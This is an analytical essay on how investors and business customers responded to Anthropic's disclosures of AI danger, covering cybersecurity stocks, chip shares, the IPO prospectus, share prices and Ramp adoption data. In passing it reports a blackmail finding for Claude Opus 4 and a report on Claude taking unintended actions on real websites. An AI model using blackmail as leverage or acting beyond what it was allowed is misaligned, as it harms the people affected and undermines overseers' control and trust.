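Analysts and journalists offered three explanations for the falls, with different implications for which shares should fall and for how long. The most common is that AI models able to find and repair flaws will take over work that security companies now charge for. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at JonesTrading, said in Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) that if Mythos was as strong as it seemed, it showed both the weakness of existing software and the progress AI was making against older software companies.

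If investors were worried about replacement, companies that scan code for flaws should have fallen furthest, and some did. JFrog, which helps companies manage the components of their software, lost nearly a quarter of its value on 20 February. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* called that drop the clearest signal in the sell-off. Tenable, whose business is finding vulnerabilities, lost more than CrowdStrike on both 23 February and 27 March.

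But Okta also lost more than 9 percent on 20 February and more than 7 percent on 27 March, although it manages employees' logins, which a tool that reads code does not do. The investment bank Berenberg, quoted in Sharecast's *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026), distinguished tools that help programmers write safer code from "runtime" security, which protects running systems. It estimated that the first group made up about 1.2 percent of the cybersecurity market. Even if Anthropic took all of that business, an average security company would lose about 1.2 percent of its potential sales, but the First Trust fund fell 2.1 points more than the market on the day of the leak. Investors may reasonably have expected AI companies to enter other parts of the market later. Berenberg called the wider sell-off harsh, though it thought the news was bad for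 Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7.

Barclays said in February that the sell-off "seems incongruent" because its analyst did not think the new tool competed with any company the bank covered, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, made the same argument on LinkedIn. He had an obvious interest in doing so, but later share prices supported him. Tenable and Rapid7, two of the companies Berenberg considered most exposed, gained 22 and 24 percent in the first three weeks of May.

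### Would attacks raise spending on security?

The opposite explanation is that a model able to break into computers will frighten companies into spending more on defence. Kumaresan's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (2026) reports that the investment bank Stephens said on the day of the leak that AI like Mythos might increase cyber threats instead of reducing the need for security. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Mythos Triggers Cybersecurity Race* (2026) reported on 13 April that the fund manager ARK Invest had said in a newsletter that Project Glasswing would help security companies. Both firms gave these opinions while share prices were low, before the recovery made such views popular.

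The recovery is the main evidence for this view. From its low on 10 April, the First Trust fund gained 11 percent by the end of the month and another 32 percent in May. From the start of May to the 21st, CrowdStrike rose 46 percent, Palo Alto Networks 38 percent and Fortinet 54 percent, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026). Two sector funds, opened in 2014 and 2019, were on course for their largest monthly gains yet. Benzinga concluded that April's pessimists had been right about the technology but wrong about customers, who responded to a new threat by spending more.

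The timing of the gains supports this conclusion less well than their size does. Mythos became public on 7 April, but two of the biggest daily gains in the Global X fund's recovery, 4.9 and 5.0 percent, came on 7 and 8 May, according to MarketBeat's *Global X Cybersecurity ETF (BUG) Chart & Stock Price History*. Fortinet had just reported quarterly revenue of $1.85 billion, against the $1.73 billion that analysts expected, and raised its forecast for the year. Its managers attributed the higher forecast to the construction of AI data centres. Some of its customers may also have been worried about Mythos, but the managers did not cite that as a reason.

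Part of the gain was also a rebound from earlier losses. By the middle of May, the Global X fund was only 1.6 percent above where it started the year and still 10 percent below where it had been twelve months earlier. A fund that falls 20 percent must rise 25 percent to recover, so a record month is less impressive when it follows a bad start to the year.

Security companies may well have sold more because of Mythos. Early in June, Reuters' *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026) reported that the announcement had increased demand for cybersecurity software. CrowdStrike's shares nevertheless fell 7 percent that day, because its sales forecasts did not meet the very high expectations that had already pushed up the price. Investors stayed optimistic about the sector, though. The iShares cybersecurity fund had returned almost 50 percent for the year by 25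 November, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI is about to put security companies out of business.

### Was software already falling?

Some of the losses would probably have happened without Mythos. Investors had been selling shares in software companies since the start of the year, fearing that AI would let customers do without them. By the morning of 9 April, the S&P 500 Software and Services Index had fallen nearly 26 percent in 2026. According to Quinn's *Claude's Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at Robert W. Baird, described the February fall in security shares as a continuation of a "panic-driven, narrative-led selloff" that began when Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. Ten days before the Mythos leak, Gannatti and Kuramshina of WisdomTree, which sells investment funds, wrote in *Disrupted or Discounted?* (2026)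 that investors had already cut the sector's valuations sharply.

The prices on 9 April support this explanation. The software index was down 3.1 percent by late morning, close to the 3.9 percent that the First Trust cybersecurity fund lost over the full day. Intuit, which makes tax software, and Workday, which makes software for personnel departments, also fell. Investors reacting only to a model that finds security flaws would have had little reason to sell those companies. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said that older worries about AI and about private lending to software companies were returning.

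A general decline, however, does not explain the timing of the drop on 27 March, when the security fund fell more than twice as far as the S&P 500, or the 9-point gap in the week of the Mythos launch, when the market as a whole was rising. The Mythos news probably set off another round of selling among investors who were already nervous. It may have mattered more as a reminder of how fast AI was improving than as evidence about hacking.

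### Product news and danger news

Comparing the February launch with the Mythos draft helps separate the effect of an ability from the effect of a warning about it. In both cases, Anthropic's news was that Claude could find software flaws that people had missed. In February, it offered this ability as a service, saying that Claude had found more than 500 flaws in publicly available code. The Mythos draft described a stronger version of the ability as a danger. If the warning itself moved share prices, they should have moved more after the Mythos news.

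The February launch produced the larger one-day reaction. On 20 February, CrowdStrike trailed the S&P 500 by about 8.5 percentage points, with the index up after the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's tariffs, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/20/2026* (2026). On the day of the leak, it trailed by 4.2 points. The Global X fund's shortfall in February was about 5.5 points, also roughly twice that of either the First Trust or the iShares fund in March. Investors evidently sold these shares even without a finding that a model was dangerous.

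The comparison has several weaknesses. Investors who feared AI competition may have sold in February and had less left to sell in March. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, noted that the Global X fund had fallen to its lowest level since November 2023. Claude Code Security was also immediately available to some customers, while Mythos was an unreleased model known only from a leaked draft. The fall on 23 February is less useful for the comparison because Anthropic had also announced its tool for modernising COBOL programs. IBM, which sells the computers that run many of those programs, lost more than 13 percent that day.

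A warning might also make shares fall less than a product launch does, because it raises hopes of more spending on cyber defence as well as fears of competition from AI. This would fit the figures for February and March, and the recovery after April. The same pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that the leak was old news by March because OpenAI had introduced Aardvark, a similar security tool, about four months before the February launch.

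### What the falls imply for Anthropic

Investors took the reported ability seriously enough to sell shares, and most of them sold before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners could test the model. But these were shares in other companies. Even if investors expected AI to replace security companies, the business could go to OpenAI or Google, or customers could pay less for security. If investors expected fear to raise spending on security, the money would go to CrowdStrike.

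Writing about the Mythos announcement, Capital Brief called "too dangerous to release" a lovely piece of marketing copy and complained that Anthropic's announcements kept wiping billions of dollars off the value of other companies. Both can be true, but the losses aren't evidence that the warning was marketing, because the February launch also cut other companies' valuations and it was not a warning.

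CrowdStrike's gain on 7 April comes closest to evidence about demand. CrowdStrike was one of the few companies with the restricted access to Mythos that Perry Metzger said looked like a privilege, and its shares did 4.5 percentage points better than the First Trust fund on the day of the announcement. They did 3.5 points worse than the fund on the 9th, and over the four days from the 7th to the 10th the two returns were within half a point of each other. Palo Alto Networks, which also had access, fell by the same 3.9 percent as the fund on the 9th. If investors thought early access gave a security company a valuable advantage, they changed their minds within the week.

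## Investors in AI companies and Anthropic's share price

Cybersecurity share prices are indirect evidence of how investors see Anthropic, because those investors were betting on other companies. Since 19 November 2026 investors have been able to bet on Anthropic itself. The warnings continued while Anthropic prepared to list. The first in that period came in early September, when Jacob Coxon resigned over the dangers of AI.

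### What investors said when asked

Axios asked analysts and investors whether talk of AI catastrophe worried them, and reported their answers in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" and said that whether a company might end civilisation isn't necessarily a question that comes up in meetings. Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on how much revenue AI companies could earn, given how fast they had grown.

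An investor can ignore extinction even while believing in it. Suppose there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that makes every asset worthless. Then for any asset

value today = (1 − *p*) × value if humanity survives

Raising *p*, the probability of an existential catastrophe, from 1 percent to 10 percent lowers the value of Anthropic's shares by about 9 percent, but it does the same to shares in a supermarket chain. An investor therefore gains nothing by selling one to buy the other. Axios also noted that existential risk is hard to hedge.

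The argument doesn't hold for a smaller disaster that ruins one AI company and leaves everybody else's savings intact. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that operational or security failures with real financial consequences concerned him far more than the end of humanity. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, which lost a good part of its market value after releasing a flawed software update. If other investors agree with Malek, a report that Claude had damaged a customer's systems should hurt Anthropic's shares more than an essay about extinction. The closest case was Anthropic's October report about unintended actions on real websites, but it came out about six weeks before the shares were listed.

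The danger of AI models could even help Anthropic. If the models are powerful enough to threaten companies and governments, both will have to spend money on AI to defend themselves, even if they could once have postponed it. Singh also said that the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the series of meetings with investors before a company sells shares. This is the most direct support from anyone in finance for the claim that danger increases demand. However, it is an analyst's opinion about attention, and the spending on AI defence might go to OpenAI, Google or a security company.

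Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some investors feared that talk of doom could backfire by persuading the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, which would dilute existing shareholders. If the government received new shares equal to 10 percent of the existing ones and paid nothing, each old share would lose about 9 percent of its value (1 ÷ 1.10 = 0.909). An investor who put the chance of that at one in five would value the shares 1.8 percent lower, so the warning would have to raise expected profits by about as much to keep the price unchanged. Intervention was a realistic worry by September, since the government had already forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June.

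The article quoted only four people, and Kedrosky said that investors were "all over the map". Within days, however, investors had a warning they could trade on.

### The fall in chip shares on 14 September

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, agreed in public. Investors could first respond in the main American markets on Monday.

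| Index or share | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% |
| Arm (chip designer) | −9.74% |
| Nvidia (largest maker of AI chips) | −3.36% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% |
| Communication services companies in the S&P 500 | +2.79% |
| Palo Alto Networks | +13.1% |
| CrowdStrike | +13.85% |

The figures for the broad market come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The figures for the chip index, Arm and the security companies come from *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮，美债破5%叠加银行利空，美股遭遇三重利空围剿* (2026) by the Chinese financial site 金融界, which reported that all 30 companies in the chip index fell and that the index had its worst day since 1 July.

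Investors did not sell everything connected with AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that on Monday morning Alphabet rose almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that a slowdown might suit these companies. They must keep building data centres as long as models keep improving, but if progress stalls, they can stop building and use the capacity they already have, so their spending falls while their revenue keeps growing. That lower spending would reduce Nvidia's revenue.

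The essay therefore moved prices mainly because investors took it as news about future spending on chips. Investors who had just become convinced that AI was about to escape human control would probably not have bought Alphabet shares. Like Amodei's January essay, it was a general warning rather than a disclosure of dangers in a model, although Amodei wrote it after alarming demonstrations of what models could do in cyberattacks.

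The gains for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are that day's best evidence that investors expected compulsory spending on security. Software companies such as ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose by around 4 percent, perhaps because slower AI progress would give them more time before AI competed with them. The two security companies rose more than three times as much, so investors probably expected an additional benefit for them. Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo, predicted that a push for safeguards would bring more investment in cybersecurity and AI monitoring tools, according to *深夜全线跳水，AI芯片重大变数，后市怎么走* (2026) in the Chinese securities newspaper 证券时报.

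Other bad news arrived on the same day. The yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 percent, oil rose after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at 88 percent. This news would explain why chip shares did more than 5 percentage points worse than the S&P 500 only if chip shares are unusually sensitive to interest rates, which they may be. 郑 (2026), in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, reported that Nvidia lost 8.32 percent in the five trading days after 4 September. The fifth of those days was the 14th, so Nvidia had already lost about 5 percent by the time Amodei published his essay.

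Several investors doubted the effect would last. Billy Leung of Global X said that three chief executives agreeing to control their pace would not change spending on chips and power. Luria pointed out that no company had announced a halt to training: "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down."

Anthropic had no listed shares in September, so the fall does not show how the essay affected the company. That weekend, according to a Reuters report repeated by 证券时报, Anthropic was negotiating for Nvidia to invest up to $10 billion in its flotation. Nvidia then lost $176.6 billion of market value in one session. The timing is some evidence that Amodei was not writing to please investors, because the essay risked upsetting one of the biggest.

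OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which the press reported two weeks later, is hard to use as a comparison because OpenAI has no listed shares either. The nearest substitutes are the share prices of Microsoft and SoftBank, two of its large shareholders, but neither would be a sensitive measure. Microsoft held roughly a quarter of OpenAI after a restructuring in 2025. If the shelving had cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent from its March level, Microsoft's stake would have fallen by about $11 billion, which, as with Alphabet, is too little to show up in the share price. OpenAI makes up a larger part of SoftBank's assets, but SoftBank also owns most of Arm, so a day like 14 September would hide the effect of any news about one unreleased model.

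### Ninety-three pages of risk

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Semafor's business writers called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried drafting the disclosure to shareholders themselves (*How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). Anthropic published its own risk factors on 26 October. They filled 93 pages, or 28 percent of the prospectus, compared with 38 pages, or about 15 percent, for SpaceX. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that almost none of those words concerned the risks to people other than investors.

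American law gives a company good reason to list too many risks in its filings. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly listed shares can sue the company if its filing misstated or left out an important fact, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They cannot recover if they knew about the problem when they bought, so listing a risk makes it harder for shareholders to sue over it later.

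Shareholders can claim up to the difference between the price they paid, capped at the offer price, and the lower price at which they sold. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. On 24 November the price touched $75.61. If every buyer had sold at that price and won in court, damages would have been 980 million × $7.39, or about $7.2 billion. An extra page of risk factors takes a lawyer a few hours to write. The securities regulator discourages padding by asking for specific risks and requiring a short summary when the section runs past 15 pages, but this is a weak deterrent compared with damages on that scale.

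Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, so a long list is normal. Frankness, nervous lawyers or a wish to look powerful could each produce 93 pages, so the length is weak evidence for any of them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed under the same law and listed 38 pages of risks. The gap needs some further explanation, and Anthropic's recent security incidents and its quarrel with the government over export controls may be part of it.

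The wording of Anthropic's risk disclosures is more informative than their length. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage on human extinction, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Mowshowitz noted that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passage leaves open whether Anthropic's management shares these concerns. Amodei's essays are far blunter. The prospectus opens by describing cures for major diseases and faster economic growth, and Ortutay reported that Anthropic presented going public as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI.

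Anthropic was blunter in two other passages, writing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The law probably influenced this wording too. American courts have allowed shareholders to sue over filings that described a danger as hypothetical when it had already happened, so a careful lawyer would insist that a filing say what has already happened.

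The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that for five years talking about extinction did Anthropic very little harm and helped to set it apart from its competitors, whereas a risk factor in a prospectus is a legal statement of what management believes could go wrong. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than a blog post would be that the company takes a danger seriously. But shareholders sue over dangers that a company left out, and they have little reason to sue over one that it exaggerated. The filing can show that Anthropic thought a catastrophe worth mentioning, but it gives almost no indication of how probable the company thinks one is.

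### The first eleven days of trading

Buyers had more than three weeks to read about the risks before Anthropic sold its shares, and demand was still strong. The company had expected a price between $70 and $78 but set it at $83, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*. That valuation was below the company's earlier hopes, since the September reports of Nvidia's interest had mentioned a figure of about $2 trillion. Because all the buyers received the same prospectus, nobody can know what they would have paid if Anthropic had never mentioned extinction.

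Anthropic's shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, reached $115.10 and closed at $97.17. The close was 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Banks typically set the offer price below what they expect the shares to trade at, so a first-day rise is normal and does not necessarily show enthusiasm.

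| Date | Closing price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% from the offer price |
| 20 and 23 November | about $87.60 | −9.8% over two days |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% |
| 25 November | about $82.80 | +1.1% |
| 27 November | about $91.90 | +11.0% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% |
| 1 and 2 December | about $111.80 | +5.0% over two days |
| 3 December | about $121.00 | about +8% |

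The approximate prices are calculated back from the percentage changes that news outlets reported on the following trading days. The exact prices for 24 and 30 November come from Faisal's *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (2026) and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

On 24 November the shares closed below the offer price for the first time. *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported that the cause was "not immediately clear", and quoted the analyst Dan Ives, who thought investors were moving their money into other companies. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported that CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, each fell 8 percent that morning, so some of the fall in Anthropic's shares had to do with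 AI shares in general. Anthropic's shares fell even though the bank Canaccord had just predicted that they would reach $135.

The shares recovered just as abruptly. At the close on 3 December they stood about 46 percent above the offer price. The next morning they rose for a seventh trading day in a row and touched $124.08, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). The newspaper also reported that the shares would join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Funds that track the index will have to buy them regardless of anyone's opinion of Claude, and other investors may have been buying ahead of those funds.

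### The training delay of 30 November

Before the market opened on Monday 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose by roughly 7 percent when trading began, and the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that they had jumped "on the news". This was the first time anyone could watch Anthropic's daily share price respond to one of its safety measures. The rise fits the demand claim, since the company became more valuable after announcing a sacrifice for safety.

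As in any event study, the 7 percent has to be set against the shares' usual movement. The record before the delay contains three single-day changes and one change over two days, which is divided by √2. The typical daily move *s* is then

*s* = √[(9.8² ÷ 2 + 6.5² + 1.1² + 11.0²) ÷ 4] ≈ 7.3 percent

The opening rise was about the size of a typical day's movement. Allowing for the uncertainty of an estimate based on only four numbers, a share like this would move by at least 7 percent on about two days in five. With so little data, a researcher would normally want to see a move of around 20 percent before attributing it to a particular cause.

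This calculation is slightly unfair to the critics, because shares usually move less between one day's close and the next day's opening than over a whole day, so a 7 percent rise by the opening is more unusual than a 7 percent rise by the evening. But the shares had made a similar move in the other direction on 24 November, when they fell as low as $81.28 before the market opened, about 7 percent below the previous close. Twenty-four minutes after the opening they were down 9 percent, and nobody could say why.

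The whole day's gain of 15.9 percent is harder to dismiss as chance. It is about 2.2 times the typical move, and chance alone would produce a move that large about one day in ten. The Nasdaq Composite also rose 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), which makes the gain a little less remarkable. But only about a third of the gain came at the open, when the first trade was at $96.63, 5 percent above Friday's close, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). The rest came during the day, when the essay was already public. Some investors may have needed hours to digest it, and others may have been reacting to something else.

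Investors who believed a rumour about revenue had another reason to buy. Seventeen minutes after the opening, with the shares up 8.85 percent, 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) attributed the rise to revenue and did not mention the delay. A well-known leaker had posted that Anthropic's annualised revenue for November was ahead of expectations, and the analyst Jeff Pu expected it to grow by about 10 percent from October's $81 billion.

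Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought them overblown. Shares linked to cryptocurrencies, which also depend on cryptography, fell on the Monday while most of the market rose, so some investors probably took the rumours seriously. If that is why they bought Anthropic, the rise would be a response to a frightening ability, which is close to what the demand claim predicts, except that the company had disclosed nothing. An encryption scare cannot have been the only thing holding up the price, because the shares set another record on 3 December, the day US agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some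 Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

The shares were also rebounding before Amodei published anything. They had gained 11 percent on the Friday, after falling to $73.85 earlier in the week. Chip companies rose on the Monday too.

Investors could also have welcomed the delay for reasons that have little to do with a reputation for safety. A company that can pause for six weeks may be further ahead of its competitors than investors had assumed. Postponing a training run postpones some spending, and tighter security lowers the chance that somebody steals a model worth billions. In the essay that announced the delay and the security measures, Amodei also proposed compulsory testing, audits and limits on using AI to build better AI. Investors who expected such rules to burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic might have bought shares for that reason alone.

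The size of the opening rise is also a reason to doubt that the delay caused it. Seven percent of Anthropic's market value on the Friday was about $85 billion, while six weeks of revenue at October's rate comes to a little over $9 billion. If the delay explains the rise, investors valued a six-week pause in training at about nine times the company's revenue over the same period. They may have done so if they believed the pause greatly reduced the chance of a ruinous accident, but a mixture of rumours and a rebound is a more plausible explanation.

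Anthropic's shares rose, although investors had reason to see the delay as harmful. In its prospectus, Anthropic had told them that its business would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. By Mowshowitz's reading, it had also indicated that it would not slow down unilaterally, yet five weeks later it briefly did. The rise makes it less likely that investors regarded the delay as a disaster, but even this is uncertain because the share price ordinarily moves so much. If ordinary daily movements are as large as those before the delay, an opening rise of 7 percent is consistent with any true effect between a loss of about 13 percent and a gain of about 27 percent.

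## Business customers after danger disclosures

Payment records measure customers' behavior more directly than share prices, which reflect investors' expectations. Businesses supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). If danger disclosures raise sales, more businesses should start paying Anthropic after a disclosure than otherwise would have, or existing customers should spend more.

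### Counting business customers

The most widely quoted monthly comparison of AI developers comes from Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for other businesses. Ramp counts a business as Anthropic's customer if it paid Anthropic anything during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's data with two surveys. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product. In the spring, 19.8 percent of the US Census Bureau's nationally representative sample reported using AI in the previous two weeks. Nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 people McKinsey surveyed in 97 countries said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business.

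Much of the gap comes from who is in each sample. Ramp's customers are disproportionately startups and technology firms, as SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) points out. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, therefore overstated adoption by reporting that "more than half of all businesses" had paid for AI. The surveys have better samples, but their headline figures don't distinguish Claude from ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether a disclosure by one developer affected its sales.

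The developers also publish their own counts. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported more than 7 million workplace seats, and PitchBook reported that Anthropic had over 1,000 customers paying more than $1 million a year. Seat counts can't be compared with counts of large contracts, and each company chooses which figure to publish and when.

Ramp's data also miss free tools and anything a firm buys outside Ramp's system, and a payment doesn't show that anyone used the product. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) put the sample at more than 50,000 businesses in May 2026. By the autumn it had passed 85,000, so some of the change may come from new firms joining Ramp. The latest figures are also provisional. Ramp first estimated July spending on AI among its top 1 percent of firms at about $7,400 per employee, then raised the estimate to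 $9,873 two months later.

The biggest weakness of Ramp's adoption rate is that it gives every customer equal weight. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. If an alarming system card led half of those firms to halve their spending, revenue would fall by 20 percent and the adoption rate would not change.

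### The monthly figures

Most of the figures below come from Ramp's monthly letters, starting with *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). SaaStr reported the figures for September 2026.

| Month | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | |
| November 2025 | about 15.1% | 34.8% | |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% | |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | Amodei's essay on catastrophic dangers |
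| February 2026 | 24.4% | about 35% | Dispute with the Pentagon |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% | Mythos leak on the 27th |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | Mythos launch on the 7th |
| May 2026 (new method) | 41.0% | 39.5% | |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% | Return of both models |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% | Anthropic's risk report; OpenAI's disclosures about Astra |
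| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% | Amodei's essay on slowing AI; shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | Anthropic's report on actions on real websites |

The jump between April and May is mostly due to a new method, introduced in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, that captures more spending by large companies. Under this method, Anthropic gained 2.5 points in May and OpenAI lost 0.1, so their revised April figures must have been about 38.5 and 39.6 percent. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* had announced that Anthropic took the lead in April, the month of the Mythos launch, but on the revised figures OpenAI was still about a point ahead.

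Anthropic's growth slowed in April, when it should have sped up if the Mythos warning had attracted buyers. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reported that Anthropic gained 2.8 points in January. The company gained 4.9 points in February, 6.3 in March and 3.8 in April, and the gains kept shrinking until the autumn. The leak could have added little to the March figure, because it came with only five days left in the month.

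Revenue growth did not jump either. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by about $7 billion a month in the first quarter and about $8.5 billion a month between the end of March and late May, while monthly percentage growth fell from roughly 49% to 25%. Neither measure changed sharply enough in April to need Mythos as an explanation.

The blackmail finding of May 2025, which dominated coverage of Claude Opus 4, also had no visible effect on the share of businesses paying Anthropic. That share rose from 7 percent in March 2025 to about 12.2 percent in September, or just under a percentage point a month. According to Ramp, Anthropic's gain of 2.1 points in October was its second largest on record, after 3.6 points in March, so neither May nor June can have brought a gain of more than 2.1 points.

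The October 2026 report, about Claude's unintended actions on real websites, is the best recent test of how customers respond to a misbehaviour finding. Anthropic gained 1.1 points of adoption that month and OpenAI gained none, but spending on tokens grew 0.5 percent at Anthropic and 2.1 percent at OpenAI, so which company had the better month depends on the measure. Any effect of the report may also be too small to see. If one in a hundred of Anthropic's customers had left because of it, the company's adoption rate would have dropped by 0.45 points, less than it moves in many ordinary months.

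### Coding, computing capacity and prices

Businesses had other reasons to buy Claude. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* traces Claude's rise to engineers and enthusiasts who adopted it early and then brought it into their companies. Engineering teams still accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Ramp judged Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to be roughly as good as OpenAI's cheaper Codex. Yet in February Anthropic was winning about 70 percent of first-time buyers who chose between the two companies, and Kharazian wondered whether Claude had simply become "cool".

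Anthropic also lacked the computing capacity to meet demand in early 2026. It limited use on every plan, and Ramp reported that Anthropic was turning away revenue. This weakens the evidence from April. Even if the Mythos launch had made thousands of businesses want more of Claude, rate limits and outages might have stopped them from buying it, leaving the payment data much the same. The adoption rate is less sensitive to these limits than revenue, since a new customer who hits a usage limit has still paid.

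By the summer, lower prices were holding back revenue. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* estimated that the average price of a million tokens had fallen 41 percent from its March peak, to $0.68. According to SaaStr, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $6.84 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by $5.40 billion between the second and third. SaaStr cites an estimate that price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, which would explain about two-fifths of the $1.44 billion difference. Summer holidays and slower growth among the heaviest users may explain some of the rest. Alarm over the August risk report could also have contributed, but the figures provide no evidence of this.

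### The June withdrawal

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes June 2026 especially hard to interpret. It must have reduced Anthropic's sales, yet Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reported that Anthropic's adoption rate rose 1.4 points while OpenAI's was flat. The older Claude models stayed on sale, and a business that paid for any of them still counted as a customer, so the adoption rate could hardly have reflected the withdrawal.

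The government's order may also have been good publicity, by attracting buyers who wanted a forbidden product. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* described Fable 5 as so good that the government briefly blocked its release. Anyone could buy Fable 5 from July, but over the following month it made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of the money they spent on its models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI and 23 percent of their spending on its models.

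Ramp attributed the low share to price. Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as Sol, and many businesses did not think the extra performance was worth it. The data come from a more technical group of firms than Ramp's usual sample, so the true share was probably lower. One month is a short trial, and some companies may have hesitated to depend on a model that had just disappeared overnight. But this is the nearest thing to a market test of a model known for being dangerous, and price appears to have mattered more to businesses than that reputation.

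### The Pentagon dispute

Another episode in early 2026 did coincide with faster growth. Anthropic clashed with the US Defense Department over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, and OpenAI drew a backlash for making its own agreement with the department. The singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz publicly adopted Claude afterward. In March the department designated Anthropic a security risk, though a judge temporarily blocked the designation. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reported that businesses "shrugged it off", and Anthropic had its largest monthly gain.

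Anthropic's growth had already been speeding up for several months, so the dispute may have had little to do with it. People who downloaded the Claude app in sympathy would not change Ramp's count unless their employers also started paying. More importantly, Anthropic's new admirers were responding to a refusal, not to a disclosure of danger in its model. If the episode did win customers, it would suggest that businesses or their staff like a supplier that appears to have principles. Either way, the official warning about Anthropic did not scare off many buyers.

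### Who got Mythos, and who paid

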